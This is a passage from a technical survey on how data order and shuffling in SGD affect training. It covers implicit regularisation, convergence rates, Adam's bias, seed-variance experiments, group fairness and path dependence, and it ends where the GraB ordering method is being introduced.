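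In another of their constructions, mini-batch training succeeds but reaches a different solution from full-batch training. Each example's features point along an axis belonging to its class, and their lengths vary freely. With one example per batch, SignSGD and normalised SGD (which rescales every gradient to length 1) both reach zero loss, and the direction of the weights depends on how many examples each class has, not on the feature lengths. With full-batch training, the direction instead depends on the hardest examples, however common they are. Batching therefore changes which solution training reaches, but every reshuffled order leads to the same one. In terms of the three quantities, the average effect is large and the spread in the final direction is zero.

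Momentum brings the result back towards the full-batch solution because it averages gradients from successive batches, and the differences between batches cancel over an epoch. With 10 batches per epoch, the proven guarantee requires a momentum setting β of at least about 0.999. A smaller β was enough in an experiment on 200 synthetic examples in 10 batches, where normalised SGD missed the maximum-margin direction without momentum, came closer with β = 0.5 and converged to it with β = 0.99. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch, restores the full-batch solution exactly for any batch size, though the proven convergence rate is slower. These theorems cover linear classifiers. The evidence for neural networks comes from a two-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, which behaved broadly similarly.

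### The average of the order term

For plain SGD on a general loss, the average effect of shuffling follows from the order term derived in the previous section:

η² Σ_j Σ_{k before j} H_j g_k

Smith and colleagues average it by pairing every order with its reverse. Each pair of batches then contributes both of its possible entries equally often, so the average over all orders is half the sum over all pairs, counted both ways round:

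(η²/2) Σ_j Σ_{k ≠ j} H_j g_k

Write C for the loss on the full training set, C_k for the loss on batch *k*, and *m* for the number of batches. If the sum included the missing terms with *k* = *j*, it would equal *m*² times the Hessian of C times the gradient of C. A Hessian times the gradient of the same loss is half the gradient of the squared gradient length, so the average order term becomes

(η²/4) ∇( m²‖∇C‖² − Σ_k ‖∇C_k‖² )

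The part with *m*² is not peculiar to SGD. Gradient flow, the smooth path that infinitely small steps would trace, picks up the same term over an epoch because the slope changes along the way. Only the sum over batches is left to explain, and gradient flow reproduces it if the loss is changed to

C + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇C_k‖²

After one epoch, the weights, averaged over all batch orders, lie close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss that adds a penalty to the original. The penalty arises because no batch follows itself within an epoch.

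The penalty favours places where the batch gradients are short. It splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇C‖² + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇C_k − ∇C‖²

The first part also appears in full-batch gradient descent with the same step size. The second part penalises disagreement between batches. Under sampling with replacement from the same batches, a batch is as likely to be followed by itself as by any other, so the second part drops out of the average over an epoch. The second part is therefore the average effect of shuffling relative to sampling with replacement.

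In the toy model, the modified loss has its minimum at 1.533 for η = 0.1, compared with the exact average of 1.541. At η = 0.01 both are 1.504. The weight shifts towards B's minimum because B's loss is more strongly curved, so moving slightly towards B shrinks B's gradient by more than it enlarges A's.

The penalty's strength depends on the learning rate η and on which examples share a batch, but not on which order the generator produced. If the examples are regrouped at random into batches of size B, the expected disagreement is nearly proportional to 1/B, so the penalty depends on η/B. Single-class batches would usually increase the disagreement and so strengthen the penalty.

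An average over orders can still describe any one of them poorly. In the toy model, the two repeated orders settle at 1.62 and 1.46. Each is 0.08 from their average, which is twice the size of the average effect. Smith and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the mean and not individual runs. They expect the variance to matter less than people commonly suppose, because shuffling cancels the randomness at first order.

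### What the penalty can choose between

If a model can fit every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so the penalty is zero there too. Smith and colleagues point out that the original and modified losses then have the same global minima. The penalty therefore doesn't favor one perfect fit over another, but it can still influence which one training reaches by changing the path training takes. It can also affect the result if training stops before the errors reach zero.

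When some error remains, the penalty can directly determine which solution training finds. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and always predicts their product. It is trained with squared loss on two batches, one with target 1.5 and the other with target 0.5. The full loss is lowest wherever *ab* = 1, so all points on that curve are equally good solutions. Full-batch gradient descent started at (2, 0.5) stays there because the full gradient is zero.

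A batch update instead multiplies *a*² − *b*² by exactly 1 − η²*r*², where *r* is the batch's current error. The two batches have different targets, so their errors can't both be zero, and *a* and *b* move steadily closer together. With η = 0.1, one epoch from (2, 0.5) reduces *a*² − *b*² from 3.75 to 3.72 in either batch order. This agrees with the modified loss, whose penalty along the valley is proportional to *a*² + *b*² and is smallest at (1, 1). If both batches had target 1, training would stay at any point it reached in the valley.

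Sampling with replacement also moves the weights towards the balanced solution, because the rule for *a*² − *b*² holds for any batch at any time. Averaged over one epoch, this method lacks the disagreement penalty, but its random excursions from the valley produce a similar drift over many epochs. The preference for the balanced solution here comes from finite steps on batches that disagree, whether or not they are sampled with replacement.

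### Experiments with the penalty

To test whether the implicit penalty explains the benefit of a large learning rate in a real network, Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly. If it does, a small learning rate with the explicit penalty should do as well as a large one. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate, without momentum or batch normalisation.

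The results agreed with this. At a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, an explicit penalty improved test accuracy, and the best penalty coefficient was 2⁻⁶. The best learning rate without the penalty was also 2⁻⁶, which the formula predicts because η and the coefficient play the same role in it. Without the penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy. With the penalty coefficient set to 2⁻⁶, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both.

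Many researchers instead attribute the benefits of SGD to the amount of random noise in its updates, which depends on η/B. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues addressed this explanation by modifying SGD to take *n* small steps on each batch before moving to the next. This leaves the noise unchanged to first order but divides the implicit penalty by *n* when the total step per batch is held fixed. With the learning rate tuned for each *n*, the best test accuracy after 400 epochs fell from 93.5 per cent with one step per batch to 88.8 per cent with 16, even though the latter made 16 times as many updates.

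These results support the penalty as an explanation for why moderately large learning rates help. They are weaker evidence about shuffling, because the experiments varied the learning rate, the penalty, the batch size and the number of steps per batch, but not the sampling scheme, and full-batch descent has part of the penalty too. The reported accuracies average the best five of seven runs, using each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training, which favours settings with erratic results. The derivation assumes small steps, which rarely holds in real training, so the close match between the two optimal settings may be partly luck.

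### Large curvature and flat directions

*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, by Beneventano, relaxes the earlier analysis's assumption that the product of learning rate, number of steps and curvature is small. It lists common training setups for ImageNet, a large image collection, in which the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch is already between about 5 and 470 before multiplying by the curvature. Beneventano's analysis allows large curvature but still requires the product of learning rate, number of steps and gradient to be small. That is plausible mainly late in training, or on plateaus where the gradient is nearly zero.

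He finds that an epoch of shuffled SGD differs on average from the same number of steps of full-batch descent, or of SGD with replacement, by one extra step on a regulariser. As in the small-step analysis, this regulariser penalises disagreement between gradients, but it also weights each direction by curvature. The weight is usually close to zero along strongly curved directions, so shuffled SGD behaves there, on average, like SGD with replacement. The weight keeps its full value along flat directions, such as those along the floor of a valley of equally good solutions, so training drifts along them towards places where the examples' gradients agree.

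Such a drift can also move training away from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. Beneventano shows that if the negative curvature in that direction has size λ and the regulariser has some slope along it, the average trajectory escapes in a number of epochs proportional to 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors. He contrasts this with earlier bounds of order 1/λ² and 1/λ^3.5 for methods that escape by random noise, but the comparison is indirect because those bounds count steps and his counts epochs.

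In a small experiment, Beneventano fitted a shallow network to a W-shaped set of points. Full-batch gradient descent reached a poor local minimum within 400 steps. Shuffled SGD, started from that minimum with the same learning rate, crossed the flat region around it and reached a global minimum. SGD with replacement also reached a global minimum, but took longer and oscillated more. He therefore claims that the two forms of SGD cross flat regions differently, but says they might not converge to different minima.

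Both main theorems in this work hold "in expectation over batch sampling", for a single shuffle as well as for random reshuffling, so their regulariser describes an average over possible shuffles. Individual orders do enter the proof, which begins with the deviation of a single trajectory and then computes the moments of that deviation. But the theorems don't show that each permutation has its own regularising effect, although people sometimes cite the work as proof of this. A claim that one permutation favours a different solution from another would need a separate argument, such as the commutator calculation in the previous section, or a measurement.

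### Faster convergence

Separate theoretical work studies how quickly each scheme approaches the minimum. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the error under random reshuffling can fall as 1/k² in the number of epochs *k*, compared with 1/k under sampling with replacement. Safran and Shamir also work out how the error depends on the number of examples *n*. The last column applies their rates to 50,000 examples and 64 epochs and ignores constant factors, so only the large ratios are meaningful.

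| Scheme | Rate at which the error shrinks | 50,000 examples, 64 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Random reshuffling | 1/(nk)² + 1/(nk³) | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Single shuffle | 1/(nk²) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sampling with replacement | 1/(nk) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order, worst case | 1/k² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The rates for the two shuffled schemes are exact, up to constants, for quadratic losses in one variable. After one epoch, the first three schemes all have an error of order 1/n, and the advantage of reshuffling grows with the number of epochs. A badly chosen fixed order is worse than sampling with replacement unless there are more epochs than examples, which Safran and Shamir call an often unrealistic regime.

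A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so these results do not show a preference between solutions. However, Safran and Shamir trace the error of reshuffling to a variance and a bias, and the bias arises because the gradients within an epoch are correlated. That correlation also moves the average weight in the toy model from 1.50 to 1.54. In convex optimisation this shift is an error that a smaller step size reduces, but in a model with many good solutions it can favour some of them over others.

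Speed can also indirectly affect which solution is found. If two shuffling schemes drift along the same valley at different rates, they will be at different points when training stops after a fixed number of epochs. An experiment on inductive bias therefore has to follow both schemes until they stop moving, because stopping earlier can confuse a difference in speed with a difference in their final solutions.

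### Batch noise and Adam

The stored averages in Adam and AdamW change the calculation. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, replace an optimiser that remembers past gradients with an approximately equivalent one that has no memory but includes a correction, and then average the correction over all permutations of the examples. For SGD with momentum β, written in the normalised form of the previous section, the memory adds this penalty to the loss:

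η β/(2(1 − β)) ‖∇C‖² + η β/(2(1 + β)) × (variance of the examples' gradients)/B

Both parts favour smaller and more consistent gradients. At β = 0.9, the coefficients are 4.5η and 0.24η.

For Adam, memory can push in the opposite direction. Its two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how long it remembers gradients and squared gradients. With full batches, the correction penalises the sum of the absolute gradient components with a coefficient of

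β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

The coefficient is zero when the two settings are equal, −10 for the pair 0.9 and 0.95 that many language-model projects use, and −990 for the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. A negative coefficient biases training towards large gradients, so full-batch Adam with the default settings is biased towards sharper regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more.

Batch noise adds to the bias towards flat regions, and it adds more when batches are smaller or β₂ is higher. The net effect of raising β₂ depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale, which is the variance of the examples' gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that raising β₂ strengthens the bias when batches are much smaller than twice the noise scale and weakens it when they are much larger.

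They tested the prediction by training a small Transformer, the network type behind modern language models, on a small text collection until it overfitted. With small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score, and the trend gradually reversed as batches grew. A 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating data showed the same reversal in its measures of sharpness.

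The theory ignores several terms, replaces each weight's noise level with a global average, and averages over individual orders. Cattaneo and Shigida describe its predictions as directional and acknowledge that the evidence linking flatness to generalisation (performance on new data) is mixed. Even so, their result means that conclusions about SGD cannot simply be applied to Adam. Whether the combined bias of a shuffled run favours flat or sharp regions depends on the batch size and optimiser settings, so shuffling has no single inductive bias across training procedures.

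### Full-batch training as a counterexample

Random batches do not seem necessary for good generalisation. Beneventano cites a 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues in which strongly regularised full-batch descent performed as well as SGD, although full-batch training has no order, since every update uses every example. Their explicit regulariser was very similar to the one Beneventano derives for shuffled SGD.

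The finding is a serious objection to the view that good generalisation depends on something special about random sampling, but it doesn't count against an average effect. The modified-loss theory predicts that an explicit penalty can stand in for SGD's implicit one, and Beneventano presents the study as support for that theory. Smith and colleagues had already made a similar substitution by replacing a large learning rate with a small one plus a penalty, though they still trained on batches.

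A penalty on batch gradients, such as Σ_k ‖∇C_k‖², still depends on which examples are in each batch, but not on the order of the batches, because the sum is the same in any order. If such a penalty restores the performance of SGD, that performance may depend on the composition of the batches but not on their order.

Equal test accuracy also doesn't show that two procedures found the same solution, as Jordan's repeated runs illustrate. Smith and colleagues put the computational overhead of differentiating their explicit penalty at typically five to ten times. Shuffled SGD gets a similar penalty without extra computation, which is a practical reason to keep using it even if full-batch training can match its accuracy.

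## How much models differ from one random order to another

The theory so far mostly concerns averages over random orders. But each training run uses only one order, so anyone training a model also needs to know how much models differ between orders.

### Changing only the order seed

To isolate the effect of training order, Jordan fixed the seeds for the starting weights and the augmentation, then trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 with new order seeds. He also varied each of the other two seeds alone and all three together, with 4,000 runs per condition.

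In short runs, each source of randomness supplied part of the variance. After one epoch, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 1.33 percentage points with all three seeds varying, and varying only one seed produced 25 to 40 per cent less variance. After 64 epochs, varying one seed produced about as much variance as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.158 points with only the starting weights varying, about the same with only the order varying, and 0.160 with everything varying. With 4,000 runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.002, so the difference between 0.158 and 0.160 is within the noise.

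Jordan then kept all the seeds fixed and multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first update, had a similar effect. The two networks disagreed more when he altered the weight earlier in training. These experiments largely reproduce a 2021 result by Summers and Dinneen, although Jordan found that the result depends on training for long enough. Over thousands of updates, even a tiny difference has time to grow where the loss surface curves downwards.

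### A language model and an image generator

Researchers have repeated the comparison on only a few kinds of model other than small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter language model for 16 epochs (passes over the data) on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when they varied both the starting weights and the order, 0.0076 when they varied only the weights and 0.0072 when they varied only the order. Each run repeated one permutation in every epoch, so the last figure measures the spread from shuffling once rather than from random reshuffling, which draws a new order each epoch.

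The experiment used only five models per condition. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed results has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The true standard deviation for the order-only condition could therefore lie between 0.004 and 0.021, and the ranking of the three conditions means little. The experiment does suggest that order alone can produce roughly as much spread as both sources together.

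Larger collections of repeated language-model runs usually change the starting weights and the order together. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way from seed to seed, apart from a few outliers. Each seed in the main comparison set both the starting weights and the order, so that consistency can't be attributed to either.

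In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied an image-generating model. They scored it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's encodings of generated and real images; lower is better. Their training method adds fresh random noise at every update, so a run has three intended sources of randomness: starting weights, order and this noise. They trained about 25 networks per condition for 400,000 updates each and scored every network on ten separate sets of 50,000 images. When all three sources varied, the mean FID was 34.7 and the standard deviation between networks was 0.438. The standard deviation was 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied and 0.221 when only the order varied.

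| Experiment | Everything varied | Only starting weights | Only order | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, accuracy in percentage points | 0.160 | 0.158 | about the same | 4,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, loss | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 | 5 |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.221 | 24 or 25 |

Training order produced the least spread of any source in the image experiment, but it's uncertain whether it produced less than the starting weights. With 24 or 25 runs, the 95 per cent intervals overlap, at about 0.17 to 0.31 for order and 0.23 to 0.41 for weights. Order alone clearly produced less spread than all the sources together, which differs from Jordan's result.

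Dufour and colleagues describe networks that differ only in training order as mostly near-identical, with an occasional bad run, but an appendix to their paper reports no such minority of outliers in any condition. They base the description on a skewness of 0.74, which is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero with 24 runs. So there is no good evidence yet that unlucky orders produce a distinct class of failures.

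### Why the contributions do not add up

The variances measured by changing one source of randomness at a time add up to more than the total variance, so the sources do not make separate contributions. In the image experiment, changing only the order produced 25 per cent of the total variance, changing only the weights 45 per cent and changing only the noise 59 per cent, which adds up to 129 per cent. Kim and colleagues' two single-source variances add up to 163 per cent, and Jordan's three to about 300 per cent.

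An example with two coins shows how this can happen. Suppose a run is lucky if both coins land the same way up. Half of the runs are lucky whether someone tosses both coins or keeps one fixed and tosses the other. Tossing either coin alone therefore produces all the variance, and the variance can't be divided between the coins because each affects the result only in combination with the other.

The same reasoning applies to a training result *Q* that depends on starting weights and order. Its total variance splits into three parts: W, the variance between starting weights after averaging over orders; O, the variance between orders after averaging over starting weights; and I, the interaction, which comes from particular combinations of the two. Averaged over the values at which the other seed is fixed,

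variance with both varied = W + O + I

variance with only the order varied = O + I

variance with only the weights varied = W + I

Both single-source experiments include the interaction, so their sum exceeds the total by I. If both match the total, as in long CIFAR-10 training, W and O must be zero and the interaction accounts for the whole total. In that case, an order that gives a good result from one set of starting weights is no more likely than any other order to give a good result from another set. Kim and colleagues' figures imply 23 per cent for W, 14 per cent for O and 63 per cent for I, but five runs are far too few to make this breakdown reliable.

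The excess in the image experiment could be due to chance, since a variance estimated from 25 runs is often wrong by more than 29 per cent. Dufour and colleagues have better evidence for an interaction. They combined 10 sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of order and noise, and ranked the starting weights within each pairing. The rankings agreed only partly, with a Kendall's W of 0.41 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). The set of starting weights with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. When they instead ranked the pairings for each set of starting weights, agreement was between 0.11 and 0.13, which was indistinguishable from chance, so how well a pairing worked with one set of starting weights was almost no guide to how well it would work with another.

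In Jordan's setting, it would therefore be misleading to attribute the spread to the order. Training is unstable, and changing the order is one of many ways to disturb it. Fixing the shuffle does not make results steadier if anything else still varies, even the rounding in the first update.

The image generator fits this account less well. Dufour and colleagues also retrained it 24 times with every seed fixed, so the runs differed only through the small rounding errors that arise when several processors share a computation. In most runs these errors moved the final weights apart by 5 to 6 per cent of their length, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047, and scoring noise alone would account for about 0.04 of that. When the order changed, the standard deviation was 0.221. Since a slight disturbance didn't produce the full spread in this model, a different order must do more than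 disturb the run.

Older studies disagree about which source of variation matters most, and the length of training may partly explain why. According to Jordan, Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that order changed predictions less than starting weights did when the learning rate was below its best value. In 2021 Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the order had no effect on how often runs disagreed, while fixing the starting weights made them disagree less often. Bouthillier and colleagues reported the opposite ranking that same year. Dodge and colleagues found that order and starting weights contributed comparably in their grid of fine-tuning runs. A network that trains briefly or with small steps stays closer to its starting point, so its starting weights should matter more. The ranking should disappear once training is long enough for any disturbance to grow to full size. This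 would reconcile some of the results, but nobody has rerun the experiments with only the length of training changed.

### Equal quality, different errors

Much of the spread in test accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set. Suppose that over many runs, a network gets test photograph *i* wrong a fraction ε_i of the time, and that its errors on different photographs are independent. Its error rate on *n* photographs is then an average of *n* biased coin flips, with variance

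(1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i)

For Jordan's main set of 60,000 runs, each lasting 64 epochs, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Independence also held for nearly every pair of photographs. In one pair, the first photograph was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and the second in 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be classified correctly in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the measured figure was 21.83 per cent.

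Subtracting the coin-flip variance leaves the variance in accuracy on the whole population of such photographs. Jordan estimates its standard deviation at 0.033 points, which is less than a quarter of the spread on the test set. With a fresh test set, the runs would come out in a largely different ranking. (This has consequences for anyone who picks a favourable seed, a practice that a later section takes up.)

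Some of this variation is unavoidable if the runs as a group are well calibrated, meaning that of the photographs that 30 per cent of runs label as cats, about 30 per cent do show cats. Jordan proves that for two-class tasks, calibration makes the variance in test error approximately the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. The error of a classifier that gets 10 per cent of 2,000 test examples wrong should then have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between runs, even if every run is equally good. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in the measured spreads.

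The language models also made substantially different errors despite having nearly identical losses. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained models. From their fitted curves, a single 300-million-parameter model has a loss of about 3.60, and an average over unlimited models of that size would reach 3.34. The improvement is about 30 times the standard deviation between single models. Averaging could not help that much if the models made the same mistakes. Varying only the data order gave most of the benefit, slightly more than varying only the starting weights.

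Networks that differ little in accuracy on familiar data can differ more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the spread in their underlying accuracy on several test collections. The spread was 0.034 percentage points on the standard test photographs and 0.071 on a newer set collected to match them. On three collections that differ from the training photographs, it ranged from 0.179 to 0.257 and was highest on sketches. The experiment varied all the seeds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

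Fine-tuning can also be unstable on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, again with all seeds varying. The underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The claim that runs are nearly equal in quality therefore holds only for some training recipes, and it can fail with a larger model.

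### Reshuffling and fairness between groups

Average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on particular groups of people changes. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict from ten facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, using data on 195,665 people in California. They measured fairness between women and men with average odds, which is the mean of two gaps, one in how often the network correctly identifies high earners and the other in how often it wrongly labels low earners as high earners. Zero means equal treatment by this measure. For example, if the network identifies 80 per cent of high-earning men and 70 per cent of high-earning women, and wrongly labels 12 per cent of low-earning men and 8 per cent of low-earning women, average odds is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points.

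Researchers trained 50 networks for 300 epochs in each of three conditions. When both the starting weights and the order varied, the fairness gap differed widely between runs, although the overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) hardly changed. The range was just as wide when only the order varied, but much narrower when only the starting weights did.

The gap also changed between epochs within each run. Ganesh and colleagues recorded it after every epoch from 100 to 300 and calculated how strongly it correlated between runs. Each run reshuffled its data every epoch, but runs with the same order seed used the same order at each epoch. The average correlation was 0.94 between runs with the same order seed but different starting weights, and 0.04 between runs with the same starting weights but different orders. The pattern held under other conditions.

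| Setting | Correlation with a shared order | Correlation with shared starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income, default settings | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Predicting employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Recognising smiles in photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Batches of 16 instead of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Larger network | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 30 per cent dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

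(Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Runs with a shared order also shared their dropout pattern, so the figure in the last row isn't due to order alone.)

These correlations rule out the coin-flip explanation that accounts for most of the spread in CIFAR-10 accuracy, because independent errors in two networks could not make their fairness gaps move together for 200 epochs. An order that widens the gap for one network widens it for nearly all of them. In the variance breakdown, O is therefore large and W is small, the reverse of a spread made entirely of interaction.

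Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest of the groups formed by sex and income. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once between epochs was almost twice the share in any other group, and two measures of the network's uncertainty were also highest for them. Because the data contain so few high-earning women, a run of batches that happens to include more or fewer of them can shift the boundary between the two predictions, and many of them lie close to it. The group is so small that such a shift barely affects the overall score.

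### One epoch in a chosen order

Ganesh and colleagues then tested how much of the preceding training mattered. They took 1,000 saved networks from different epochs of 50 runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The longer the shared sequence, the more alike their fairness gaps became. Batches from the end of an epoch that had left another network especially fair moved the gaps towards that fair value, and batches from the end of an especially unfair epoch moved them the other way. Batches drawn at random from those epochs also made the gaps more alike, but at no predictable level of fairness. The last batches of an epoch therefore largely determined the fairness gap.

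That allowed them to design a training order by choosing a ratio of high to low earners among the women. They built batches with exactly that ratio until one kind of example ran out, then put the leftover examples at the beginning of the epoch in random order and these batches at the end. Every example still appeared exactly once. They trained 50 already trained networks for a single epoch ordered this way and found that the chosen ratio controlled the accuracy on each group. Overall accuracy changed little for moderate ratios and fell noticeably for extreme ones.

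One epoch with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women in the final batches made the networks about as fair as standard methods for reducing bias did. When those batches had one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women, the networks became less fair than they were after ordinary training. This unfair order also reduced fairness in networks trained with two methods meant to prevent bias, though one method limited the damage by adjusting the loss as the gap changed. The other method already gave extra weight to under-represented groups, so adding the balanced final batches biased the networks against the majority.

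This custom order changes both which examples share a batch and when each batch appears. Its effect comes from a chosen order, so it is not part of the spread across random orders. The composition of the final batches drives both the effect and the spread in this case, but the designed epoch used far more lopsided batches than a random shuffle is likely to produce.

The main network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and the larger one in the table had only two layers. For the smile task, a pretrained network turned each photograph into a list of features, and the small network learned only from those. It is an open question whether order would dominate fairness in a large network trained end to end.

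The learning rate may matter as much as the size. Jordan lowered his to zero by the end of training, so his last batches could hardly change the network. Ganesh and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.001 and describe no decay. If the rate stayed constant, each new batch would keep changing their networks, as happened with the one-weight toy model under random reshuffling. They continued one run to 3,000 epochs, and its fairness gap still fluctuated. A decaying rate would be worth trying, because it could reduce the fluctuation without changing the data or the order.

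Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the spread between runs from successive epochs of one run instead of training many networks, which in their example takes a fiftieth of the computation. The distribution of gaps over epochs 100 to 300 of one run closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs, with a largest difference of 0.07 between the cumulative curves. The method works only where recent batches account for most of the variation. If the starting weights or early training had lasting effects, successive epochs would share those effects and the method would underestimate the spread.

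### Path dependence

All these experiments bear on path dependence, the broader sensitivity of a trained model to the details of its training. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger discuss it in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can substantially alter how the final model generalises, and what the model learns early affects what it learns later. When it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same solution, and one can predict that solution from the procedure's inductive biases without following the course of training. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open which description fits real networks better.

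Training order could plausibly have a lasting effect on which solution a network learns, or only a small one. Once a network has one way of solving a task, the examples it solves produce little further gradient, so training does little to teach it a second way, and whichever solution it learned first may persist. However, a late phase of training may replace early solutions with a better one, or the data may favour one solution so strongly that training reaches it in any order. Many routes of low loss may also connect apparently different solutions, which would let training move from an early solution to another.

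The best-known evidence for high path dependence comes from fine-tuned language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The models had evidently learned different rules that gave nearly the same results on the ordinary test sentences.

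Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that such models fall into clusters. Loss stays low along a straight line between the weights of two models in the same cluster, but becomes high between models in different clusters. The clusters also generalise differently. Some models rely mainly on which words occur, and others use rules of thumb about sentence structure. The runs therefore seem to have settled on different solutions, rather than varying randomly around one.

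Neither study varied order alone. McCoy and colleagues changed the order together with the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, and Jordan's ImageNet and paraphrase experiments varied all the seeds. Dodge and colleagues held the starting weights fixed while changing the order, but they measured performance on ordinary validation data, and Sweeney's comparison of shuffle seeds measured only loss. Among the studies described here, the one by Ganesh and colleagues comes closest, since it varied order alone and found that overall scores were stable while gaps between groups were not. But it measured those gaps in familiar data, and its networks were small and mostly trained from scratch. If fine-tuning is as unstable as long CIFAR-10 training, order alone would probably produce the differences that McCoy and colleagues saw. This is an inference from a different kind of network.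 A grid like the one Dodge and colleagues used, scored on the doctor-and-lawyer sentences, would test it directly.

The case for low path dependence rests mainly on Jordan's results. Changing one weight by 0.1 per cent was enough to alter his trained networks, yet they had almost the same underlying accuracy and made nearly independent errors. This could mean that the networks reached a single kind of solution, with random variation in the doubtful cases. However, they could also have learned a mixture of different rules that score equally well. Accuracy on familiar data can't distinguish these two explanations, and McCoy and colleagues' models would have passed the same test.

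A common objection to much of the argument for path dependence is that a model can be highly sensitive to its data but not to the order of that data. In the linear regression example from the previous section, training from zero reached the weights (1, 2, 1) in every order. Changing the second example's target from 3 to 6 moves the solution to (0, 3, 3), again whatever the order.

In neural networks, too, a large effect from changing the data doesn't show how much runs on the same data will differ. Jordan changed his CIFAR-10 training in two ways, once by removing 80 per cent of the photographs and once by removing the augmentation. Both changes lowered the mean accuracy from 94.4 to about 87.5 per cent, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the reduced data. The influence of order therefore has to be measured separately, even when there is strong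 evidence that different training sets produce different models.

Networks can be sensitive to training order without early events having lasting effects. The 1,000 networks that Ganesh and colleagues trained on a shared sequence had different starting weights, and their earlier training had differed in order and length. After one epoch on the shared sequence, most of the difference in their fairness gaps had disappeared. On this measure, the networks were very sensitive to the order of the latest batches and little affected by earlier ones, so the effect of an intervention at the start of training would probably not have lasted to the end.

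## Orders designed to help learning

Nearly all the orders compared in the previous section were random, yet some gave better models than others. This raises the question of whether a good order can be chosen in advance. A good order might help training reach a low loss in fewer epochs, which is all that most of the theory covers, or it might produce a better final model.

### Keeping partial sums near the average

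Partway through an epoch, plain SGD has moved the weights along the sum of the gradients so far. Full-batch steps would have moved them along the average gradient. By the end of the epoch the two agree to first order, but in between the weights can stray from the full-batch path, and SGD then computes the later gradients in the wrong place. Write g_t for the gradient in position *t* and ḡ for the average over the training set. A good order keeps this quantity small:

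max over *k* of ‖(g_1 − ḡ) + … + (g_k − ḡ)‖

Mathematicians call this the herding problem. For *n* gradients of length at most 1, the largest partial sum in a random order is typically about √n, while the best algorithms keep it nearly constant as *n* grows.

The obvious method is greedy selection, which picks, at each position, the remaining example that leaves the partial sum shortest. Its main drawback is that it needs every example's gradient in memory, which Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022), in *GraB*, put at more than a gigabyte even for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also argue that greedy selection can do far worse than a random order, and give an example with equal numbers of the vectors (1, 1) and (4, −2). But the example works only if the average isn't subtracted first, and their own version of the greedy algorithm subtracts it. The two vectors then become exact opposites,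 and greedy selection alternates them.

GraB, short for gradient balancing, avoids storing the gradients. For each example in the current epoch, it does the following:

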